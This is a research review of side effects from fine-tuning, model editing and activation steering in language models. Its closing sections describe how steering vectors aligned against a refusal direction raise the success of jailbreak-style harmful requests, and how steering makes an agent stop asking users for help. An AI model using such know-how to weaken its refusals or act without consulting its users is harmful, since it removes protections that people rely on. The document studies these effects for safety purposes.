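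Some of the resemblance could also come from rounding when the weights are stored. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that rounding to a common 16-bit format can account for much of a small update. In the last training stage of one released model, 52 percent of the weights didn't change, and only 3 percent of the update's components were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

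A weight update can have singular values like those of noise and still not affect the model as noise would. Altaf took the difference between the weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen3-0.6B, kept its singular values, and replaced its directions with random ones. Adding the resulting matrix to the base model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5 to 5.8 percent, whereas the real update produces a chat model that scores 64.5 percent in its own prompt format. So, at least in this model, the many weak components of the real update can't point in arbitrary directions, or they would have ruined the model's accuracy.

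Altaf also edited the update directly. Deleting the weaker components that together held 59 percent of its energy lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on 300 problems. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the full test, but neither kind of shrinking clearly helped on a harder science test. Although the deletion used a different cutoff from DG-Hard's, it removed mostly weak components, and the model needed some of what was removed.

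The near tie in recovery between WiSE-FT and DG-Hard is harder to interpret. If the damage grew with the square of the bulk's size, as the shared part in the sign-reversal test does at small doses, halving the bulk would undo 75 percent of the damage, which is almost exactly what WiSE-FT achieved. Removing the bulk should then undo nearly all of the damage, but DG-Hard, which removes it, undid only 81 percent, so some of the damage probably comes from the components DG-Hard keeps.

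The pattern of the losses is the strongest evidence against scattered damage. After training on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. Random changes can also cause such a drop, as Altaf's experiment shows. But the same model still solved 26.4 percent of much harder mathematics problems, down from 53.2, which would be odd if noise had destroyed its ability to calculate. Of the nine benchmarks, the four that rose by at least 3 points are all multiple choice, and the four that fell all require a written answer.

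The model seems to have learned a habit from multiple-choice training, perhaps that of not writing out its reasoning, and carried it over to questions where it didn't belong. Yet DG-Hard raised the GSM8K score to 81.6 percent, and WiSE-FT raised it to 85.9. Either the bulk carried part of the habit, or weakening the update by any means was enough to stop it. Neither possibility fits the idea that the damage was a random residue.

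### Damage from large components

LoRA provides a further test because its updates have no bulk. A rank-16 update has at most 16 components with nonzero strength. In a matrix with thousands of components, the median strength is therefore zero, so DG-Hard's threshold is also zero and the method changes nothing. LoRA usually causes smaller losses than full fine-tuning, but not always. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, rank-16 training on Winogrande lowered the Qwen model's HellaSwag score from 50.6 to 6.1 percent.

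Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, traced such forgetting to particular large components of the weight matrix. They decomposed the whole matrix before and after fine-tuning, rather than the difference between the two, and looked for strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that had a low cosine similarity with every direction in the original. They call these *intruder dimensions*. Such directions can exist even though the original ones span the whole space, because a direction spread evenly over 4,096 original directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with each.

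LoRA produced many intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. In a small model trained at several learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the amount of forgetting. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor below 1. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, a factor of 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the trained task by 0.1 percent. As a control, they shrank an old direction of similar strength instead, and forgetting increased.

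That well-controlled experiment shows that large components can do damage the new task doesn't need, so a component's size is a poor guide to whether it is wanted. The number of intruders didn't depend on the random seed, so this kind of damage is systematic across training runs. It can't explain the losses that DG-Hard repaired, because those came from full fine-tuning.

Altaf fine-tuned two small models on Wikipedia text with the words in random order, which leaves little to learn beyond how common each word is. The resulting weight updates were more concentrated in a few strong components than updates from training on instructions, normal text or code. In the smaller model, a single component held 21 percent of the update's energy on average.

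The other control used preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. Altaf swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs. The properly trained model preferred the better answer in 65 percent of new pairs, and the control did so in 51 percent, which is about chance. Their updates were still almost equally concentrated, so an update can be far above noise without encoding what the developers intended to teach.

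### Training twice and comparing the weights

The most direct way to separate noise from signal is to train again with another seed. If the bulk is noise, two runs should share the large components but have unrelated bulks. Abro and Tahir used only one seed for each model and task, so they couldn't check this.

Altaf comes closest. Treat two weight deltas as long lists of numbers and compute the cosine between them. If each delta consists of a shared part and an unrelated part that belongs to its own run, then

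cosine ≈ energy of the shared part / total energy

For two runs on instruction data, the cosine was 0.19 in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.42 in a SmolLM2 model with 0.36 billion. Runs on different kinds of data had cosines below 0.01, except for normal and scrambled versions of the same text. So the shared part is specific to the data, but most of the energy isn't shared. The two instruction runs used different samples of examples as well as different seeds, so their cosine doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone.

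Altaf then compared the 16 strongest output directions in each matrix, on a scale where 1 means two runs use the same 16-dimensional space. Runs on the same kind of data scored between 0.26 and 0.51, while random directions scored 0.02 to 0.04. This supports half of DG-Hard's theory, though even the strongest directions differ a good deal between runs. Altaf didn't compare the weak components separately, and nobody else seems to have published that comparison.

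The company already has five fine-tuned models and could do it in an afternoon. For each component of one model's delta, the engineers would measure how strongly another model's delta, Δ_B, does the same thing:

tᵢ = uᵢᵀ Δ_B vᵢ

In the earlier example, the strengths 12, 5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 might become 9, 4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. The second component would then be repeatable, even though DG-Hard deletes it. In a real bulk each tᵢ would be tiny, but summing sᵢtᵢ over thousands of weak components estimates how much of the bulk's energy the runs share. As with repeated answers, multiplying results from independent runs avoids an upward bias.

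The deltas must come from full fine-tuning, because low overlap between LoRA deltas is little evidence that they have different effects. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), LoRA updates from different seeds had a cosine of only 0.026, yet the changes they made to the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.93. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that each run keeps much of its random starting matrix on the input side. Across two seeds, the strongest output direction agreed at 0.99 but the strongest input direction at only 0.07. Even perpendicular matrices can produce identical outputs. If the first two numbers of every input are equal, for example, one update may use the first number and another the second. Full fine-tuning has no random starting matrix, but its deltas could also differ in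 this way while having the same effect, so the engineers should also compare what the two bulks do to real activations.

Averaging repeated runs can also reduce the erratic part of the delta, without relying on any theory of the spectrum. *Model Stock* (2024) reports that image models fine-tuned with different seeds lie at about the same distance from a common center, and that weights nearer the center perform better. The models would be arranged this way if each delta combined a shared part with an unrelated part, and the unrelated parts were equal in size. Averaging the company's five deltas would divide the energy of the unrelated parts by five. If 19 percent of the energy were shared before averaging, as in Altaf's Qwen runs, the shared portion would rise to 54 percent.

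Even if the two bulks were unrelated, they could cause nearly the same drop in arithmetic performance, like the random noise in the two-option calculation. The engineers could test this by adding the second model's bulk to the first model's large components. If arithmetic performance falls just as far as it did with the original bulk, the drop is a directional effect, even though the individual weights vary erratically across training runs.

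## Model editing: what long series of edits do to the rest of the model

Editing one fact shows side effects more clearly than fine-tuning, which teaches a model many things at once. If the company's engineers update the daily limit for a painkiller, they intend only that change, so any difference in the model's answers about other drugs, arithmetic or French verbs is a side effect. The only unclear cases are consequences of the fact, such as how many tablets a patient may take. The engineers can also repeat the procedure with thousands of facts and watch the side effects build up.

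### What the three scores measure

Researchers usually report three scores, under varying names:

- *Reliability*, also called efficacy or success rate, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new fact when asked in the wording used for the edit.
- *Generalization* is the same share for paraphrased questions.
- *Locality*, or specificity, is the share of questions outside the edit's scope on which the model behaves as it did before.

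Most of the experiments use one of two datasets, ZsRE or CounterFact. ZsRE pairs each question with paraphrases and unrelated questions. CounterFact contains deliberately false facts, and it is the stricter test because its locality questions are about subjects closely related to the edited one.

Scores for edited models depend heavily on the scoring rule. On CounterFact, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. By this rule, an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scores 8 percent for reliability and 89 percent for locality. A model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50 percent on both, so a rise in reliability from 8 to 50 percent can mean that the model is ruined. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026)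 requires the right answer to be the most probable of all outputs, so a ruined model scores zero. But its locality scores are low even for healthy models, at only about 22 percent for methods that leave Llama 3's weights unchanged.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats part of an MLP as a memory. The MLP first turns the residual stream into a list of numbers, k, called the *key*. It then multiplies k by a weight matrix W to produce its output, v = Wk, called the *value*. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096.

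To correct the painkiller's limit, the engineers record the key k\* at the last token of the drug's name. They then adjust the MLP's output by gradient descent until the model gives the new limit, and call the result v\*. The missing part of the output is r = v\* − Wk\*. ROME adds

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it records which directions keys commonly use. This update turns the old value into v\* exactly, while changing the values of ordinary keys as little as possible on average.

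The output for any other key k moves by

r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

which is r multiplied by a measure of how much the two keys overlap. Suppose keys have two numbers, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the painkiller's key is (1, 1). The update then moves the output for a key (k₁, k₂) by r × (0.2k₁ + 0.8k₂). The painkiller gets the full correction, and another drug with the key (2, 0) gets 40 percent of it by accident. Without C, the formula would be r × (0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂), and the other drug would get all of it. A single edit's side effects at this layer are therefore highly structured, since every output moves along the same line, r.

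The ROME paper presents the method as a research tool that edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts many facts together by minimizing

|(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁|² + λ|ΔK₀|²

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of V₁ are their target values, and K₀ holds a large sample of keys whose values should stay the same. The vertical bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance to everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. The solution is

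Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

This is the least-squares change to one layer. In practice MEMIT spreads the work over several layers.

### AlphaEdit's projection

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter form of protection, which confines the update to directions that the stored keys don't use. It applies a singular value decomposition to K₀K₀ᵀ and collects the directions with a strength of practically zero as the columns of a matrix U₀. The matrix P = U₀U₀ᵀ then deletes everything except those unused directions. As Suresh and Hariharan write it, the update is

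Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

Here K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, I is the identity matrix, and λ now limits the size of the update. Because P removes every key in K₀, an update of any size leaves the values of those keys unchanged.

Suppose all the stored keys lie along the first of the two numbers. P deletes that number, and for the painkiller's key (1, 1) the update becomes r × k₂ if λ is negligible. The other drug, at (2, 0), isn't affected. But when the edited key lies mostly in the directions already in use, the update must be larger to make the same correction. For a key of (1, 0.1), the update is r × 10k₂, so the output for a key of (0, 1) that was missing from the sample would change by ten times the intended correction.

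Liu, Liu and colleagues show that ROME and AlphaEdit are opposite extremes of MEMIT's trade-off between new facts and preservation. Infinite weight on the new facts gives ROME's exact edits, and infinite weight on preservation gives a projection like AlphaEdit's.

### What happens as edits accumulate

Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, tested AlphaEdit on ZsRE with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

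| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The edits continue to work while the rest of the model changes, so someone who checked only the edited facts would miss those changes. ROME did far worse, with all three scores at about 0.03 after 1,000 edits. The size of the loss also depends on the model. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.88 in a Qwen 2.5 model and 0.95 in a 32-billion-parameter model.

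Suresh and Hariharan's results seem to contradict this, but their score evidently measures something different from Fang and colleagues'. Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama 3's score on unrelated questions went from 31.9 to 32.9 percent after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE. Fang and colleagues reported a locality of 0.78 for the same model after only 1,000 edits. An unedited model scores 32 percent on the first measure and would score 100 on the second, so the first must count correct answers and the second unchanged ones. As with quantization, accuracy can stay steady while many answers flip. On CounterFact, where the locality questions are about closely related subjects, Suresh and Hariharan did find a large loss, from 89 to 69 percent.

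With longer series, the edits fail as well. Fang and colleagues' overall score for AlphaEdit, the geometric mean of the three, fell from 0.82 at 2,000 edits to 0.08 at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan found AlphaEdit stable up to about 3,000 edits. At 5,000, reliability on CounterFact was between 48 and 49 percent in all four models they tested. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and the model had also lost much of its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

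One of Suresh and Hariharan's results is hard to believe. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, went from 99.8 percent reliability at 2,000 edits to 48.3 at 5,000 and back to 97.8 at 10,000. The reported standard errors imply that each score covers all the edits made so far. If the first 5,000 facts had stayed at 48 percent and the next 5,000 edits had all succeeded, the overall score would be only 74 percent. To reach 97.8, the later edits would have had to restore thousands of facts they didn't target, so a fault in the 5,000-edit measurement seems more likely. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open. The exact breaking point is therefore uncertain, although other teams also found that AlphaEdit fails in Llama 3 between 2,000 and 4,000 edits.

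In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked changes in Llama 3's weights over 2,000 MEMIT edits, applied in 20 rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general abilities held up at first, deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

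The model's performance depends heavily on these directions. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the original matrices from only the strongest components, which made up 5 percent of the summed singular values, the model kept about 63 percent of its performance. They also added random perturbations of equal length to different parts of the spectrum. Perturbing the strongest directions caused sharp losses, while perturbing the weakest had almost no effect.

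The timing fits less well, because an overall measure of similarity between the old and new dominant components stayed high at first and dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing. The rotation may also mean either that edits turned the original components or that they added new ones so strong that the originals no longer rank at the top, much like the intruder dimensions that LoRA produces.

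### Independent updates, aligned updates and runaway growth

In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of ability to "non-trivial noise" that each edit adds to the weights. When they edited GPT2-XL on ZsRE, the sum of the absolute values in the edited matrix rose by 317 percent with ROME and 61 percent with MEMIT. Fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27 percent. When they shrank the edits, the model's internal representations of facts moved back toward the original ones.

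These results show that the deviation is large and probably harmful, but size isn't evidence of randomness, because edits that all pushed the same way would enlarge the matrix even faster. How fast the deviation grows is more informative. Suppose n updates all have length a, and let c be the average cosine between pairs of them. The squared length of their sum is

n·a² + n(n − 1)·c·a²

This gives the same two growth rates as the pushes from random rewards: a√n for independent updates that average to zero (c = 0), and n·a for updates that all point the same way (c = 1). With a = 1, the lengths are:

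| Edits | Independent (c = 0) | Slightly aligned (c = 0.01) | Fully aligned (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 10,000 |

Even if the change common to all edits is too small to notice in any two of them, it dominates the total change after a few hundred. This common change is the mean effect of an edit, and the scatter is the variation of individual edits around that mean.

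The measurements fit neither pattern. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, found that the length of the edited matrix grew roughly exponentially with MEMIT, in both Llama 3 and GPT-J. They explain this with a simple identity. If C is replaced by the identity matrix, one edit changes the squared length of W by

(|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

where v_old and v_new are the values before and after the edit. If an edit replaces a value of length 3 with one of length 5, for a key of length 2, the squared length rises by (25 − 9)/4 = 4. If every edit added 4, the length would eventually grow as √n. But the editor computes its target values on the model as it currently is, and they turn out longer when W is larger. Each edit then multiplies the squared length by a roughly constant factor. With growth of 0.1 percent per edit, it would be 2.7 times the original after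 1,000 edits, 7.4 times after 2,000 and about 22,000 times after 10,000. This would explain why models seem stable for a long time and then fail quickly.

Successive edits therefore differ in size and are not independent. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) had already found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value rises steeply during editing, which raises the limit on how much one more edit can disturb other facts. In its example, the 201st edit is likely to do much more damage than the first.

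*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that no edit in its runs reduced the matrix's norm. Independent updates would produce nearly the same result, so this is not evidence of alignment. In a matrix with 59 million entries, a random update is almost exactly perpendicular to the existing weights, so it nearly always increases the norm unless it is tiny. Liu, Liu and colleagues, however, saw the norm fall sharply between some edits, especially in GPT-J.

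### Removing the suspected cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by rescaling every target value to the typical length in the unedited model, without changing its direction. They defined collapse as the overall editing score falling below a fixed level. Rescaling delayed collapse from 400 edits to 1,500 with MEMIT, and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 with AlphaEdit. It didn't make single edits less effective, so the gain wasn't simply due to weaker editing. Controlling only the length of each target value postponed collapse by a factor of about four or five, which is good evidence that much of the damage has a systematic cause.

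Liu, Liu and colleagues provide a second test. They compare methods that ignore earlier edits, methods that add the earlier keys to the part of the formula that limits the update, and a new sequential method designed to give the same weights as solving for all the edits together. For n edits, they prove that the length of W can exceed its original length by at most an amount proportional to:

- n, if the method ignores earlier edits
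- 1 + log n, if it adds the earlier keys
- a constant, if it matches the joint solution.

Their own example shows where the three rates come from. Suppose all the quantities are single numbers and an editor requests the same change r for the same key 100 times in a row. A method that ignores earlier edits adds r/2 each time, for a total of 50r. A method that accounts for earlier keys adds r/2, r/3, r/4 and so on, for a total of 4.2r. The joint solution is 0.99r, because it treats the requests as one change.

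These bounds describe the worst case, in which the edits are perfectly aligned. Growth as √n would also satisfy a linear bound, so the bound doesn't show that real edits are aligned. The bounds also assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed size. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails near collapse, when both can grow with the weights.

The experiments are more persuasive than the bounds. In a series of 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, methods that ignored earlier edits typically degraded after a few hundred, while methods that accounted for them lasted for thousands. On a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the joint-solution method still had a success rate of 91.3 percent after 10,000 edits, down from 98.8 percent after 1,000, while accuracy on MMLU went from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. The facts were the same in each case, so the content of the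 edits can't explain why some methods collapsed. Most of that must come from the way the updates build on one another.

Under this method, the length of the weights in the last edited layer rose from 191 to 214 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. Its square rose by roughly 1,000 for every thousand edits, as it would if the updates were independent and perpendicular to the original weights. So the method with the most noise-like growth did little harm, while the runaway growth of the weights under the ordinary methods destroyed their models.

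Rounding error plays a smaller part. Liu, Liu and colleagues computed the joint solution in several mathematically equivalent ways that round differently. After 10,000 edits, the version with the most accumulated rounding error had a success rate of 81.2 percent instead of 91.3, a substantial loss but far from a collapse.

Even a collapsed model can still behave systematically. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that after all 20,877 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 scored 50.95 percent on reliability, 50.95 on generalization and 49.05 on locality. If the model were guessing separately on each question, reliability and generalization would typically differ by several tenths of a point, and reliability and locality would not add up to exactly 100. The scores would fit this pattern if the model always preferred the same word of each pair, whatever the question. Two other editing methods produced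 the same pattern.

Some of the damage may vary randomly from one series of edits to another, since a different set of facts could disturb different neighbors. Liu, Liu and colleagues report no error bars because they say randomness isn't significant in this field, but that claim is worth checking. The engineers could run two series of 1,000 unrelated edits from the same base model and compute the cosine between the two total weight changes. If the individual weight changes were equal in length and had an average pairwise cosine of c, both within and between the series, the cosine between the totals would be about nc/(1 + nc), where n is the number of edits in each series. Even a c of 0.01 would give 0.91, while edits in independent directions would give a cosine near zero.

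### What projection can separate

AlphaEdit shows that the intended effect and the side effects are partly separable inside a single layer. A model has enough unused directions to store a thousand new facts with 97 percent reliability while most unrelated answers stay the same. The projection is only partly responsible for this result, because it protects the model's original knowledge from each edit but doesn't protect the edits from one another. AlphaEdit's formula also includes the keys of earlier edits, and when Liu, Liu and colleagues removed them, the method failed within a few hundred edits. MEMIT has no projection, but with earlier keys added it lasted until about 6,000 edits.

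Liu, Zhu and colleagues kept AlphaEdit above their collapse threshold for more than 21,000 edits just by controlling the length of the target values. Shorter values wouldn't have created more unused directions, so running out of them probably isn't why AlphaEdit otherwise fails at around 5,000 edits, as Suresh and Hariharan suggest it is. The number of unused directions must still have a limit, since a key has a finite number of dimensions.

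The guarantee also depends on a fixed sample of keys, so it doesn't cover a fact outside the sample whose key resembles that of an edited fact. This may be why locality on CounterFact falls even when the model doesn't collapse. With values rescaled to prevent runaway growth, Llama 3 still answered 98 percent of the edited questions correctly after 20,877 edits, but its locality on neighboring facts had fallen from 90 to 60 percent.

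Different choices of what to protect also help. Zhang and colleagues remove the part of each update that touches the strongest singular directions of the original weights. With this filter, MEMIT reached 83 percent reliability on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. The filter also makes each update smaller, so a fair control would remove an equally large part from other directions. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) rotate the weight matrix instead of adding to it. This keeps the matrix's norm and the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value exactly constant, and they report that models retain about 96 percent of their general abilities. But a random rotation would preserve the same two quantities while scrambling every output, so stable weight statistics alone don't show that a model is unharmed. The method must work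 because it chooses a rotation that barely changes the matrix's outputs for ordinary inputs.

Projection can fail from the start with some model architectures. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked well on a Qwen 2.5 model but not on Phi-3 or Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change calculated for the raw output may not have the expected effect. On CounterFact, Gemma 2's reliability rose from 13 to 45 percent while its locality fell from 86 to 55 percent. Both final scores are close to what guessing would produce, so the rise in reliability is weak evidence that the edits worked.

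Fang and colleagues' editor leaves the shared weights unchanged. It stores each correction in a separate table and applies it only when a question resembles the stored one. On Llama 3.1, its overall score stayed above 0.93 for 50,000 edits, and unrelated answers barely changed. The difficulty with this approach is recognizing paraphrases. After 100 edits to Llama 3, the editor's generalization score was 0.81, compared with 0.92 for AlphaEdit.

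## Where the division fails: side effects with a structure of their own

Dividing a change into a directional effect and scatter works well when the scatter is unpredictable. But variation across behaviors, prompts or doses sometimes follows a pattern of its own, and an engineer who averages it away loses information they could have used to predict the damage.

### A matrix of side effects

The company's caution vector might also make answers longer, less friendly or less expert. If such side effects were noise, the engineers would learn nothing about the next vector from one vector's side effects. Ong and colleagues tested this by steering one behavior at a time in two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen 2.5 model, then scoring the answers for all 67 behaviors on their list.

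For each vector, they first looked for the widest range of positive and negative doses at which no answer broke down. An answer counted as broken if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by more than 20 percent, or if too much of it was repetition. On the smaller Gemma model, the widest of these ranges was 7.5 times the narrowest, so a single dose for all vectors would have been too weak for some and too strong for others.

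They chose five doses within each range and, at each dose, sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts. A judge model scored the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores as a function of dose, then averaged the 96 slopes. That average is one entry in the *cross-effect matrix*, whose rows are the steered behaviors and whose columns are the measured ones. A full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

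Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested entries were significant after correction for the number of tests. Steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of doses. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose.

The entries are also far from independent, since a single pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. When steering makes a model explain more, the model also tends to give more examples, take more initiative and write fewer terse answers. The main pattern in unsteered answers accounts for only 9 to 10 percent of the variance, so these behaviors don't simply go together in all text. Much of what would look like unrelated side effects is therefore one effect. But about half of the significant entries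 barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

Matrices from two separate sets of prompts agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86. Finer detail was much less repeatable. On the smaller Gemma model, the correlation between the two sets was 0.66 when each kind of prompt had its own entry, but it fell to 0.28 after Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's average effect. They could reliably measure whether one behavior affects another, but not whether the effect occurs mainly in, say, coding questions.

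### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Steering a model toward one behavior can increase a second behavior even though steering toward the second reduces the first. Effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other. On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers often compare steering vectors by their cosine and expect similar vectors to have similar effects, but no symmetric measure can predict both effects, because it gives the same value in either direction. The cosine explained at most 19 percent of the variance in the effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 percent.

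Ong and colleagues instead treat causing a behavior and recognizing it as separate matters. For each behavior j they fit a *probe*, r_j, which is the direction in the activations that best predicts the judge's score on ordinary answers. They also fit a matrix W that predicts how the activations at the steered layer carry over to a later layer. Then

forecast effect of steering i on behavior j = (W v_i) · r_j

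Suppose W changes nothing and each activation consists of two numbers. Let thoroughness have the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and let uncertainty have the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Each vector increases its own behavior by 1, but the thoroughness vector also increases uncertainty by 0.5, and the uncertainty vector reduces thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so an engineer who relied on it would expect neither vector to affect the other behavior.

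The forecasts need only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model. Among the tenth of effects with the strongest forecasts, the predicted sign was right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Still, if the company acted on its ten strongest forecasts, two or three would probably have the wrong sign. For a newly steered behavior, the forecast ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39. Repeating the measurement would give a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts leave much of the repeatable structure unexplained.

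The size of a side effect follows a different rule from its sign. The behavior being measured explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in size, while the behavior being steered explained only 5 to 15 percent. Some behaviors evidently change under almost any steering. Each behavior's average sensitivity identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but calculating those averages requires measuring a matrix first.

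All the scores come from language models. A second judge ranked the answers almost identically, but when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviors, those ratings met the team's standard for agreement with the models' scores on only four.

### Separate directions, similar behavior

By the same arithmetic, vectors at right angles to each other can have the same effect. If a behavior depends on the direction (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) increase it equally. In general, n perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√n with the same direction, which is 0.45 for five vectors.

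Yap (2026) reports what looks like a case of this in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap built vectors for five traits of an AI agent (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference) and tested them on 50 tasks. The model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its actions were requests for help. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086, yet all five made the model ask for help less often, even the one meant to increase deference. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly shift a single disposition to act instead of asking.

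This result is less clear than it sounds because the autonomy score was 1 whenever the model didn't ask the user, even if it took no action. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this score, 1.29 standard deviations each, but they didn't significantly increase the number of actions other than asking, so they may mostly have stopped the model from asking. The other three vectors did increase other actions, and they are the main evidence for one shared effect. But they differed in which actions they led to. After steering toward autonomy, about half of the model's actions were running code, while after steering toward tool use, 88 percent were web searches.

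None of Yap's 35 steered conditions used a random vector, so steering strongly enough in any direction might also reduce asking. The vectors also came from four different layers, which makes most of the cosines hard to interpret. Still, low cosines clearly don't guarantee separate effects.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Loss of safety is the most important case, because it could come from either kind of change. The placebo experiments showed that random vectors also weaken refusal, so some of the loss doesn't depend on a vector's content. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the part that does depend on content in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Many of the requests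 were written to get around refusals.

Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them safer.

The vectors' geometry was a better predictor. Li and colleagues computed a *refusal direction* for each model by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. They then compared the cosine between each vector and this direction with the change in attack success as the dose increased. For the kind of attack that showed the clearest pattern, the cosine explained 85 to 91 percent of the variance in five models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made attacks succeed more often. In the smallest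 model, with 3 billion parameters, the cosine explained only 2 percent. The reported p-values imply about nine vectors per model, so a typical correlation of −0.93 has a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.70 to −0.99, which is a substantial relationship even at the weak end.

If the overlap were the whole cause, removing it should make the vectors safe. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction:

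new vector = v − (v · r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The average change in attack success, ignoring its sign, shrank by only 11 to 25 percent.

A vector's cosine with one direction can predict the safety loss well even if removing that direction restores little of the lost safety. Suppose refusal depends equally on five directions, and any vector that opposes one of them opposes the other four to the same degree. The cosine with any one direction would then predict the safety loss perfectly, but removing that direction would undo only a fifth of the loss. Li and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, and also that later layers may recreate the removed component.

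Other work supports the idea that one vector can contain several components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations for unsafe and safe answers. They found components related to refusal within the average vector, and removing those components changed the model's behavior selectively.

The refusal cosine failed to predict the measured effect on refusal in Ong and colleagues' experiments. The correlations were 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 in three versions of the test on the smaller Gemma model. However, Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline requests, at doses low enough to keep the text fluent, whereas Li and colleagues counted successful attacks. Model size may also matter, since that Gemma model has only 4 billion parameters and the relationship was also missing in Li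 and colleagues' smallest model. It is safest for the company to treat a large negative cosine as a warning, without taking a cosine near zero as evidence that refusal will be unaffected.

### Learning which part to remove

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) use optimization to find the harmful component of a steering vector instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Their method, CAST, searches for a direction, removes the part of the steering vector that lies along it, and restores the vector's original length. The search aims to maximize the probability of refusal words when the steered model receives harmful requests.

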